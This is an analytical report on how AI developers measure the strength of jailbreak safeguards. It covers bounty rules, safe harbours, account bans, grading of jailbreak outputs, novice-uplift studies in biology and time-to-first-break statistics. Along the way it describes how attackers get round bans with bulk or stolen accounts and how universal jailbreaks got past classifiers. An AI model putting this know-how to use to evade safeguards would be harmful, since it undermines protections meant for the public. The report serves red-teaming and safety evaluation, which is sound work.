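OpenAI's security bounty rules require testers to "interact only with your own accounts" unless the company authorises otherwise, and forbid them to "access, modify, or use data belonging to others". Its public safety bounty follows the same rules with several additions, according to SecurityWeek. It rewards ways of evading bans, but testers have to find them without the stolen access keys that some attackers use. No responsible company would lift this restriction, because it protects customers, but it prevents OpenAI from directly measuring how much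 stolen accounts would help attackers.

Companies can also recognise testers' accounts. Anthropic requires participants to register with an email address from HackerOne, and OpenAI's biology bounty accepts only people who already have ChatGPT accounts. This makes it easy to exempt testers from bans but harder to find out how the company's staff would respond to a stranger, which is one reason to run unannounced tests.

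Confidentiality rules limit collaboration between testers. Participants in Anthropic's bounty need permission to discuss the classifiers or other participants' identities outside the programme. OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5 bounty applied a non-disclosure agreement to "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Under such rules, two testers who have each solved half of the problem may never find each other, whereas two attackers could meet on a private forum. Some tests allow teams, and a team of two produced the clear universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public demo. But a team that forms before a test is much smaller than a community that shares discoveries for months.

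Testers may also have no published jailbreaks to copy. Anthropic used its bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to test unreleased classifiers, so outsiders had not yet had a chance to develop and publish jailbreaks for that exact system. Attackers who start months after a release can search for jailbreaks that others have published.

A bounty that pays only for answers from one model also gives testers no credit for combining sources, which attackers can do. An attacker might get seven of ten answers from a well-protected model and the other three from a more permissive model or a textbook, and would then have everything needed. A tester with the same seven answers would fall short of a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues let their testers use other AI models, but this helps only if the grading credits the combined result.

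Organisers of tests on agents have additional safety concerns. Kahn reported in October 2026 that Gray Swan requires a human to operate each agent in its Arena and bars anyone caught ignoring an agent that misbehaves. An attacker can leave an agent running overnight and may not care what else it damages.

A developer can't assume that the biases in the two directions cancel out. Suppose testers need 20 hours to break a safeguard, but would have needed 60 without the list of questions and the scores. Sixty hours may be a good estimate for an attacker who works alone, but another attacker could buy a working jailbreak in two hours. The average of those two times, 31 hours, is badly wrong for both attackers.

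### Fixed end dates

OpenAI opened applications for its GPT-5.5 biology bounty on 23 April 2026 and closed them on 22 June. Testing ended on 27 July, so the first participants had at most 95 days to test, and anyone who joined when applications closed had 35.

A deadline limits what testers try long before it arrives. A tester with 35 days left has little reason to begin an approach that might take 60 days. An attacker can begin it anyway, or wait for someone else to publish a new technique. What testers do in their last week is therefore a poor guide to what they would have tried with another year.

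Clymer and colleagues propose reducing this bias by testing continuously after release and giving testers months to search for jailbreaks. The developer would also have to keep paying for tests of older models.

### Safe harbours and the threat of a ban

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for researching a system in good faith. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies offer two kinds. A company offering the legal safe harbour "will not threaten or bring any legal action" against researchers who follow its rules. A company offering the technical safe harbour makes "all reasonable efforts to not penalize user accounts", offers an appeals process and restores accounts it has wrongly penalised.

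In return for a safe harbour, which removes some of the legal danger an attacker faces, researchers promise to stay within the agreed scope, report weaknesses promptly and avoid harming users. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies. These conditions rule out many of an attacker's methods.

The protection is also limited because a company can promise not to sue, but it can't promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, and CyberScoop describes an attempt by HackerOne to build similar protections for AI research. HackerOne (2026) launched its AI safe harbour in January, and it covers attempts to get past a model's safeguards and research into other unintended behaviour.

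When Longpre and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. Researchers could therefore follow the rules as they understood them and still lose safe harbour protection. HackerOne rejects such one-sided decisions and specifies that "safe harbor may not be removed retroactively". But organisations must opt in to its safe harbour for AI research, whereas its older one for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes. OpenAI broadened its own safe harbour after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, and its bounty rules now protect model safety research that complies with them.

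Many people test models without joining any programme, and a ban can be a serious threat to them. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban those who expose flaws. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. A suspension without a refund can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult if the company has blocked their credit card and email address.

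Researchers adapt to this threat in ways that affect which weaknesses they find. Some wait to see what happens to others before starting, and some choose milder attacks. Others study Meta's Llama models, which they can run on their own computers without an account. Longpre and colleagues base these observations on informal discussions among themselves and with their peers, and acknowledge that they exclude people who were too worried to do the research at all. The observations show that the threat deters some research, but not how much.

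The threat of a ban probably deters researchers more than attackers. Suppose a ban would disrupt $5,000 worth of an academic's other work, while an attacker could buy a replacement account for $20. A 10% chance of a ban then has an expected cost of $500 for the academic and $2 for the attacker. The academic may stop testing, and the developer may mistake the lack of reports for evidence that its safeguard is strong.

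Exempting researchers from bans would solve the academic's problem, but the developer would learn less about how well its bans work. Restoring accounts afterwards is a reasonable compromise, because the developer still sees when its system bans a researcher, and the researcher can resume testing. This works only if appeals are fast, since a researcher who waits three months for an account may not come back.

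### How Clymer and colleagues account for bans

In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer suspends an account that repeatedly makes suspicious requests, then bans it if the requests continue. Banning testers would waste time they could spend looking for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic, so the developer leaves their accounts open in the main test. It tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time, so they still have a reason to avoid bans.

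The developer sets the penalty through a separate ban evaluation. A second team tries to get around the identity checks that keep banned users from opening new accounts, and the developer records how long this takes. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer needs to do this only once for each set of checks, and may be able to rely on existing studies. Experts then adjust the recorded time to account for illegal methods that the team can't use.

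Here is an invented case. A tester spends 10 hours getting a set of requests answered and would have received four bans along the way. The second team finds that regaining access takes 6 hours each time. The evasion cost is

10 + (4 × 6) = 34 hours.

Bans account for 24 of the 34 hours, so the estimate depends more on the second team than on the jailbreaker. If experts decide, without running a new test, that a stolen identity would cut the time to regain access from six hours to two, the total falls by almost half, to 18 hours.

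Clymer and colleagues do not explain how the experts would make this adjustment. They let testers use black markets but accept that testers can't carry out illegal strategies. A developer could at least monitor what criminals charge for accounts. It would need to repeat the ban evaluation if those prices fell, even if its own identity checks had not changed.

### When adding up the hours fails

The calculation treats every ban as a delay of fixed length, but a ban can also frighten an attacker into stopping. If a quarter of the remaining attackers gave up after each ban, only 0.75⁴, or 32%, would continue after the fourth. The uplift model allows for attackers who run out of patience, but it treats six hours spent regaining access like six hours of any other work. Someone who is afraid of the police might stop after one ban, even if regaining access would take only ten minutes.

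Bans can also put attackers at risk of arrest. In Clymer and colleagues' example, staff review the most serious cases and report the users to the authorities. If each ban had a 5% chance of leading to an arrest, an attacker banned four times would have about a 19% chance of being arrested. Adding hours to the estimated time an attack takes can't represent this risk, because an arrest ends the attempt and may lead investigators to accomplices.

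A tester who faces no legal danger may accept four bans to save time, while an attacker may work much more slowly to avoid even one. The tester's result would then overstate how many bans attackers get and understate how many hours they spend on jailbreaking.

When attackers obtain accounts in bulk, the error runs in the opposite direction. Suppose an attacker spends six hours finding a seller and buying 20 accounts, then five minutes switching accounts after each ban. The total is 10 hours of jailbreaking, six hours of acquiring accounts and 20 minutes of switching. The attacker doesn't have to spend those six hours again for the next set of requests.

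| Assumption about bans | Total time | Chance that bans don't end the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Each ban causes a six-hour delay | 34 hours | 100% |
| A quarter of attackers also give up after each ban | 34 hours | 32% |
| Each ban also has a 5% chance of leading to an arrest | 34 hours | 81% |
| The attacker buys 20 accounts at once | 16 hours 20 minutes | 100% |
| The attacker already has spare accounts | 10 hours 20 minutes | 100% |

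A developer can ban an attacker's whole stock of accounts if it notices that they share a payment method or send similar requests. Anthropic did this to the operation with nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, but the operation had a second pool ready. A ban evaluation that measures only how long one person takes to replace one account would miss both the advantage of buying accounts in bulk and the risk of losing them all at once.

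## Can testers without scientific training tell whether an answer is dangerous?

When a tester gets past a safeguard, someone has to decide whether the model's answer would help an attacker. Many testers can't judge this themselves, because they are experts at jailbreaking who have never worked in a laboratory.

A "successful" jailbreak can mean up to four things:

- The model complied instead of refusing.
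- The answer is accurate.
- The answer is complete, with no essential step missing.
- The intended user could act on it.

An accurate answer can leave out a crucial step, or be complete but make sense only to someone with years of training. The UK AI Security Institute, reporting how long its experts took to jailbreak two models, warns that a model's compliance "may not be indicative of risk", because it doesn't measure whether the information is accurate or accessible to a novice. The Institute also reports that its universal jailbreaks extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards. That partly addresses accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a novice could use the information.

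### How graders score an answer

Early studies counted a jailbreak as successful if the model's reply did not begin with a standard refusal phrase. This took little effort, but it measured only whether the model complied, and did so poorly. StrongREJECT, which Alexandra Souly and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an important improvement. It gives refusals a zero and rates other replies on how specific and convincing they are, then combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1. This gives vague replies low scores, but a false answer can still score highly if it is specific and convincing.

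Most graders of this kind are language models. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders with human labels on the same answers. On a set of 400 answers, StrongREJECT agreed with the humans 89.5% of the time. The best grader, JADES, agreed 92.3% of the time. JADES breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each.

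A second set contained 330 answers and no refusals. Humans had labelled only 73 of these as successful jailbreaks, so a grader that labelled everything a failure would have matched them 78% of the time. A grader called JailbreakBench matched them 85.5% of the time, but humans had labelled more than a third of its successes as failures. It also missed some real successes, which partly cancelled out the false ones. Based on Mu's figures, it would have reported an overall success rate of about 26%, compared with 22% for the humans. A grader can therefore get the overall rate roughly right and still mislabel many individual answers. This matters because bounties pay for individual jailbreaks and developers have to fix them.

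*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found an extreme case of this with JailbreakBench's grader. Some replies introduced a step-by-step guide but gave no steps. The grader's instructions were to treat such replies as harmless, but it gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1.

Human labels are not a perfect standard either. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that judging whether a bomb design is any good takes considerable expertise, and that it is unclear whether a model acting as judge has enough.

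A developer can partly avoid this problem by comparing the tester's answer with the unrestricted model's, as Anthropic did in its first Constitutional Classifiers bounty and as Clymer and colleagues propose. The grader then only has to judge whether the two answers contain the same information. But a tester who extracts a wrong answer still gets full credit if the unrestricted model makes the same mistake. This matters less in a safety case like Clymer and colleagues', where separate tests establish how useful the unrestricted model is, but it can mislead anyone who reads the score as a measure of danger.

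The most convincing check is to try the instructions. The UK AI Security Institute scores laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) on a 10-point scale, where a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It uses two models as graders and has tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check the scores. The Institute developed this method to measure what models can do, but a developer could also use it to grade jailbreaks.

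| Grading method | Complied? | Accurate? | Complete? | Usable by a novice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | Roughly | No | No | No |
| Model judge | Usually | Only if the judge knows the subject | Only if the judge knows the subject | Rarely |
| Comparison with an unrestricted model | Yes | Only if the unrestricted model is accurate | Only if the unrestricted model's answer is complete | No |
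| Review by an expert in the field | Yes | Usually | Usually | The expert has to guess |
| Laboratory test by an expert | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though the expert may fill gaps without noticing | No |
| Laboratory test by novices | Yes | Yes, if they succeed | Yes, if they succeed | Yes |

The table is a judgement about what each method can show at its best. The last method is also the slowest and most expensive, and developers can use it only with harmless substitutes for the dangerous task.

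### How much accuracy does a jailbreak cost?

A jailbreak can make a model answer and also make its answers worse. The creators of StrongREJECT had already noticed that jailbreaks lowered models' scores on an ordinary test of knowledge. To measure the effect properly, Nikolić and colleagues used questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, got past the refusals with eight jailbreaks, and checked whether the answers were correct. They call the loss of accuracy the "jailbreak tax":

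tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

Accuracy under a jailbreak is measured only on the questions that the model agreed to answer, so a jailbreak can succeed often and still make the answers much less accurate. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B normally got about 94% of school mathematics problems right. One jailbreak reduced its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced it, and there was no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time but reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

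Nikolić and colleagues also found that jailbreaks impaired larger models no less than smaller ones. More recent evidence suggests that more capable models are impaired less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bounty hunters and professional red teams, on five of Anthropic's models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed the most reasoning.

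The results differ partly because weaker models often couldn't follow the more complicated jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result, as a persistent attacker might. The two studies used different jailbreaks as well as different models, so the models' abilities may not explain the whole difference. But the newer study is the better guide to the models that developers now worry about.

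The strongest attack in the study, an automated one called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. It also got 92–100% of attempts at 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers on three protected models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases should not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. All four work at Anthropic, which would benefit from the opposite conclusion, so self-interest is unlikely to explain the result.

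The study is less informative about long projects. It used harmless multiple-choice questions, whereas an attacker needs the model to write instructions from scratch. Accuracy fell by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task, the average loss was 40%.

Even a small loss can add up over many steps, as in the 50-step weapon project that Sharma and colleagues used as an illustration, where every step has to succeed. If each step depended on a single answer that the attacker never checked, a 7.7% loss at every step would reduce the chance of finishing to about 2% of what it would otherwise have been (0.923⁵⁰), and a 2% loss would reduce it to about 36%. An attacker who could recognise wrong answers and ask again would do much better.

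### Should testers know the right answer?

How easily testers can recognise a wrong answer depends partly on what the organisers tell them. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways of handling the correct answer in tests where a tester selects the useful parts of the model's output and submits them to a grader. The last column of the table gives this report's judgement of which attacker the testers resemble under each design, because Clymer and colleagues' safety case covers only novices.

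| Design | What a wrong submission costs the tester | Attacker it most resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the answer and penalise wrong submissions | A heavy penalty, to imitate the setback of using bad information | A novice working alone, who discovers a mistake when an experiment fails |
| Hide the answer, with no penalty | A short wait before trying again | Someone who can check answers quickly, such as a hacker who can run the model's code |
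| Reveal the answer | Very little, since the tester can usually spot the mistake before submitting | A trained scientist who already knows most of the answer |

Clymer and colleagues consider the first design the most realistic and the third the most conservative. They say one of Anthropic's bounties used the second, which their own main design also uses.

The difference between the first two can be very large. If each plausible answer from the model has a one in four chance of being right and the tester can submit one every five minutes, the tester needs four submissions on average, which takes about 20 minutes. With the same odds, an attacker who loses two weeks on each wrong answer would lose six weeks on average before getting a right one. The test without a penalty would make the safeguard and the model's unreliability look like much smaller obstacles than they are for this attacker.

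A realistic penalty creates other problems. It works only if testers don't know the answers, which is unlikely after months of work on the same requests. Developers also sometimes replace dangerous questions with safer ones, and testers may find the answers to those online. A penalty could also make testers too cautious. Someone who has extracted a correct answer but isn't sure of it may not submit it, and then the developer never hears about the jailbreak.

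Showing testers the answer prevents that mistake, but it gives them knowledge that a novice lacks. A real scientist who already knew the whole answer would gain nothing from extracting it, so the third design fits best when the scientist needs the model only to fill a few gaps.

### What untrained testers get wrong

If a bounty has a fixed list of questions and scores every answer, its testers need little scientific judgement because they can keep trying until the score is high enough. In a more open exercise, testers have to decide for themselves which answers look dangerous enough to report, and they can make two kinds of mistake.

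A tester may report an answer that is useless to an attacker as a serious safety failure. A reply full of technical terms and warnings can look alarming even if half of it is wrong or it contains nothing beyond a school textbook. The developer then spends time investigating the report and may make the model refuse harmless questions more often.

Missing a dangerous answer is worse for safety than reporting a harmless one. The most valuable thing a model tells an attacker may read like ordinary laboratory advice, such as why a batch of cells keeps dying or which of two similar reagents to order. An untrained tester might not report such an answer, and the developer would then conclude that the safeguard had worked.

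*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that such judgements are hard. People with little biological experience answered difficult questions on a computer, with or without access to several language models. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no models. But the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices must have failed to ask for the best answers or failed to recognise them. The participants included expert red teamers, so experience in testing models does not guarantee that a person can judge a biological answer. However, the study had only 57 participants, and ten of them completed all the written and multiple-choice tasks.

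An untrained tester is a good stand-in for a novice attacker in one respect, because both have trouble judging whether an answer is correct. If a tester gets three contradictory answers and can't tell which one is right, a novice working alone probably couldn't either. But a developer who wants to know how dangerous those answers are still needs someone who can tell. The tester's confusion is also a poor guide to how a trained scientist would do, since the scientist might immediately discard two of the three.

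### Writing a protocol and carrying it out

Two studies have tested whether models help novices with tasks closer to real laboratory work. In a study by the UK AI Security Institute, people without scientific expertise wrote protocols for viral recovery (producing live virus from genetic material). The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. For example, if 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 54% of the group with models would have done so.

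Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how well novices could do laboratory work themselves. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet with or without leading language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. They got safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

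The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together simulate making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models had no safety classifiers, so difficulty jailbreaking them can't explain the lack of improvement.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large disadvantage and a substantial benefit. Still, the trial is evidence against a benefit as large as the one in the writing study. If models had multiplied the odds by 4.7, about 19 people in the group with models (25%) would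 have completed the sequence, instead of four.

Other results from the trial were more favourable to the models. People with access to them did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. They also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than people without access. After the trial, the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

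### Why written and practical success diverge

Besides the instructions, a person following a protocol needs steady hands, sterile technique and the ability to see when cells are unhealthy. Participants in both groups of Hong and colleagues' study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people can learn things from watching a technique that they can't learn from text.

But the need for practical skill does not fully explain the gap between the two studies. If clumsiness had halved everyone's chance of success, the ratio between the success rates of people with and without models would have stayed the same. Something must also have reduced the advantage of having a model. People without models may have caught up. Those with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner, but the others had eight weeks and unlimited attempts.

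The models may also have been least reliable where novices needed them most. For the DNA task, they often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first orders sooner but requested the correct materials at about the same rate as those without. An expert might have noticed the errors. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer or ask a good follow-up question, whereas the standard tests of biological ability use questions that experts wrote in technical language.

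It is less clear whether practice with the models would help. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people who used the models more were not more likely to succeed at growing cells. In the UK AI Security Institute's internal studies, however, people who interacted more with the model during an experiment succeeded more often. Neither comparison was randomised, so heavy users may have differed from the others in motivation or skill.

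The trial's participants used models from mid-2025, well behind those available now. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and simplified some tasks, and they warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. For someone grading a jailbreak, the safest conclusion is that a correct, complete protocol is an important part of what an attacker needs, but how much it helps novices is uncertain until they try to use it.

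### A scale for how much a jailbreak matters

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is meant to measure how serious a hacking jailbreak is, not just whether the model answered. Ratings run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating starts from the sum of scores for capability gain (what the jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability.

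If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0 overall. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the level above what the scores imply, for example if the model reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

The scale treats skill at hacking and skill with language models separately. Capability gain covers hacking, and a jailbreak gets the highest score if its output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts. Ease of weaponisation covers language models, and the score is higher if the user needs little experience with them. A jailbreak that anybody could paste into a chat, but that produces only what free hacking tools already offer, would therefore score high on ease of weaponisation and low on capability gain.

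A professional jailbreaker with no background in hacking could therefore judge only part of the scale. They would know how hard the jailbreak was to find and use, and could count the tasks it worked on. Scoring the capability gain would require knowing what attackers can already do. Anthropic also lowers this score if the model produces many outputs and only an expert can tell which ones work, because the attacker then has to supply the expertise the model was supposed to replace. An expert who reviewed only the best output could easily overlook this need for expertise.

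A hypothetical example in the draft uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used record-keeping software for programs that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have received a high rating. Today, every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain and would rate 0. The model's output would be the same in both cases, but attackers can now find the flaw without it.

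A severity rating therefore needs a date, and whoever assigns it has to keep up with the field. A tester who remembers Log4Shell as a famous disaster might report the second jailbreak as critical. A score can also fall without the world becoming safer. If a freely available model gained a dangerous ability, a jailbreak that unlocked the same ability in a protected model would score lower, because attackers could already get that help elsewhere.

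## Does the time to the first break measure how strong a safeguard is?

A severity rating describes a jailbreak that somebody has already found. To show how hard a safeguard is to break, testers often report the time to first break, which is the working time they spend before one of them defeats the safeguard by a stated criterion. If the test ends without a break, the result is censored, meaning it shows only that a break takes longer than the time the testers spent.

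The number of hours to the first break is easy to understand, and it is an input to the evasion cost in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. But two people can watch the same test and report very different times.

### What the hours include

Suppose ten testers attack a safeguard at the same time, and one of them breaks it after seven hours of work. The team has spent 70 hours in total. If they each worked one hour a week, the break took seven weeks. A report could accurately give any of these three figures as the time to first break.

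Pooled totals can also include work done after the break. The estimate of 3,700 hours for Anthropic's public demo covers all counted participants until the demo closed, so it doesn't show how long the winning team worked or how many hours the others had spent before the break.

The criterion for a break matters at least as much. In Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers bounty, a break required all ten answers, and testers never got them. If seven had been enough, testers would have broken the safeguard nine times, or about once every 520 hours on the mean estimate of the time they spent.

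The time to the first break usually excludes testers' earlier work. An expert who has attacked similar systems for two years may need only an afternoon to break the next one, and the reported time will cover only that afternoon. Inside information can also shorten the time. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's account of tests on GPT-5.6, notes that testers developed some jailbreaks within hours but had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning partial knowledge of the system's inner workings. An ordinary user might need much longer.

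Finally, organisers stop counting time only when they learn of a break. If a tester finds a jailbreak in the first week and saves it for a larger prize, the organiser keeps counting after the safeguard has failed.

### The UK AI Security Institute's comparisons

The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, while the work took over seven hours on the second. AISI describes this as a roughly 40-fold difference in effort.

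Xander Davies, who works on AISI's red team, gave further examples in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). He called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, with two systems six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Topic, on the same model | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
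| Developer, with recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The second row means that a model's time to first break depends on the kind of harmful request. A developer could truthfully advertise five hours even if most kinds took ten minutes. AISI attributes such gaps mainly to how much work companies put into defending a topic. Some classifiers cover only one kind of misuse, and a topic with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying customers. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks, so you can't infer a safeguard's strength from the model's general ability.

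The time to the first break also depends on the attacker's access to the model. AISI broke open-weight models, which people can download and alter, about as quickly as poorly defended closed ones. Anyone with a copy can switch off a separate classifier, and the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final fix. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the safeguards as they were before those updates.

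*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. The time to first break was hours or days, depending on which of the two counts as a break.

The times to the first break in these tests (ten minutes, seven hours and six hours) are hard to compare. The first two tests were about biology and the GPT-5.5 test was about hacking, which has many more legitimate uses and is probably harder to block. AISI's testers also had more experience by 2026. The times therefore don't show that progress has stopped, but the newer two do show that a skilled team could still break leading safeguards in less than a working day.

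### What a single result can tell us

Even when two tests match in every respect, chance affects how soon somebody has the right idea. The usual way to estimate how much is to assume a constant break rate, λ, which is the expected number of breaks per hour of work. The chance of getting through *t* hours without a break is then

P(no break by t) = e^(−λt),

and the mean time to a break is 1/λ. This requires several assumptions:

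- A break is as likely in the next hour as it was in the first, however long testers have been working.
- An hour of one tester's time is worth the same as an hour of another's.
- Testers don't waste time repeating each other's failures.
- The hours are accurate and the organiser hears about every break.
- Tests that end without a break end for unrelated reasons, such as a fixed deadline, and not because the testers can see that they are about to succeed or fail.

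The figure people usually quote for Anthropic's first bounty is 3,000 hours without a break. If the break rate λ were one per 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing no breaks in that time would be e^(−3), about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The 95% upper bound on the break rate is therefore about one per 1,000 hours. There is no lower bound above zero, because an unbreakable safeguard would have given the same result.

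Such a result is compatible with a mean of 1,000 hours of work per break. At that rate, a person who worked for 200 hours would have an 18% chance of success. The result therefore doesn't show that a break needs at least 3,000 hours, as people sometimes assume.

Anthropic reported a similar result in January 2026 for its redesigned classifiers. CNAS cites more than 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. The same calculation gives an upper bound of about one break per 570 hours. This is a weaker guarantee than the older test gave, but only because testers spent less time on the newer safeguard, which may well be stronger.

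A single break is also weak evidence. If testers break a safeguard after seven hours, the 95% interval for the mean time to a break runs from about 1.9 hours to 276 hours, or almost seven weeks of full-time work. If the true mean were 1.9 hours, a test would last seven hours or more only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 276 hours, a break would come within seven hours only 2.5% of the time.

AISI's two times raise a different question, which is how much stronger the second safeguard was than the first. Treat each time as a single independent observation with its own constant rate, and round the longer one down to seven hours. The ratio is then 420 minutes to 10, or 42. If two safeguards are equally strong, the chance that the second lasts at least *r* times as long as the first is

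1 / (1 + r).

This falls to 2.5% when *r* is 39. The 95% interval therefore runs from 42/39 to 42 × 39, or about 1.1 to 1,600. The data only just rule out equal strength, and they are consistent with the second safeguard being anywhere from slightly stronger to more than a thousand times stronger.

By the same method, the interval for the tenfold difference between developers is about 0.26 to 390, and the interval for the 30-fold difference between topics is about 0.77 to 1,200. Both intervals include 1, so neither rules out there being no difference. Davies may have based these round numbers on more data than he gave in the talk, in which case the intervals would be narrower.

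More breaks would help quickly:

| Result | 95% interval, assuming a constant rate |
|---|---|
| One break at 7 hours | Mean of 1.9 to 276 hours |
| Five breaks, 7 hours apart on average | Mean of 3.4 to 22 hours |
| Twenty breaks, 7 hours apart on average | Mean of 4.7 to 11 hours |
| One break on each of two systems, with times 42-fold apart | Ratio of 1.1 to 1,600 |
| Five breaks on each of two systems, with averages 42-fold apart | Ratio of 11 to 156 |

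However, the interval for AISI's ratio probably understates what AISI learned. In the ten-minute break, the tester only had to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public, while the seven-hour break required a new universal jailbreak. The testers would presumably have used the public technique on the second system if it had still worked, so their need for a new one is good evidence of improvement, regardless of the ratio of the times. The two times also measure different kinds of work, so a formula that treats both as random searches at a constant rate doesn't describe them well.

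### Does the break rate stay constant?

Engineers use the same formula to predict when machines and programs will fail. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, a group of reliability specialists asked whether it could also describe break-ins (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993). They concluded that time was rarely the right variable, because an insecure computer can run for years without a break-in if nobody attacks it. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, which could include money, hours, experience and ability. Studying a copy of the system at home would count as effort, even though the target itself was not under attack. So would a bribe, which takes almost no time but is more likely to work if it is larger.

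They defined a security function, R(e), as the probability that a system survives effort *e* without a break. The corresponding break rate is

h(e) = f(e) / R(e),

where f(e) is the probability density of the effort needed. In the constant-rate model, h(e) is the same for every *e*. Littlewood and colleagues gave reasons to expect it to change in both directions.

An attacker's chance of breaking a safeguard in the next hour may fall over time because attackers try their most promising ideas first. It may instead rise because they learn from their failures. Someone guessing one of 1,000 passwords at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance on the first guess, but a 1 in 100 chance after 900 different failures. Another attacker could buy the list of failed guesses and start from there.

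Littlewood and colleagues thought the two tendencies might roughly cancel, which would make a constant rate a fair approximation. They also allowed that R(e) might never reach zero, so that some systems would survive unlimited effort. They presented these as open questions for experiments to settle.

Uncertainty about the safeguard can make the rate of breaks appear to fall even if no tester runs out of ideas. *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security*, by Jonsson, Andersson and Asmussen, used a mixture of constant rates to describe a component that might contain a hidden malicious function. The same mathematics applies to a safeguard of unknown quality. Suppose it is equally likely to be weak, with a mean time to break of 10 hours, or strong, with a mean of 1,000 hours. The expected rate is at first about one break per 20 hours. If testers find nothing in 20 hours, the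 chance that the safeguard is weak drops to 12%, and the expected rate drops to about one break per 77 hours. Jonsson and colleagues regarded changing rates as the normal case in security.

### The intrusion experiments

Some of the group behind the 1993 paper joined researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden to collect data on the problem. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, by Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, describes the pilot they began with. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes a later experiment in which undergraduates attacked a real distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded their activity.

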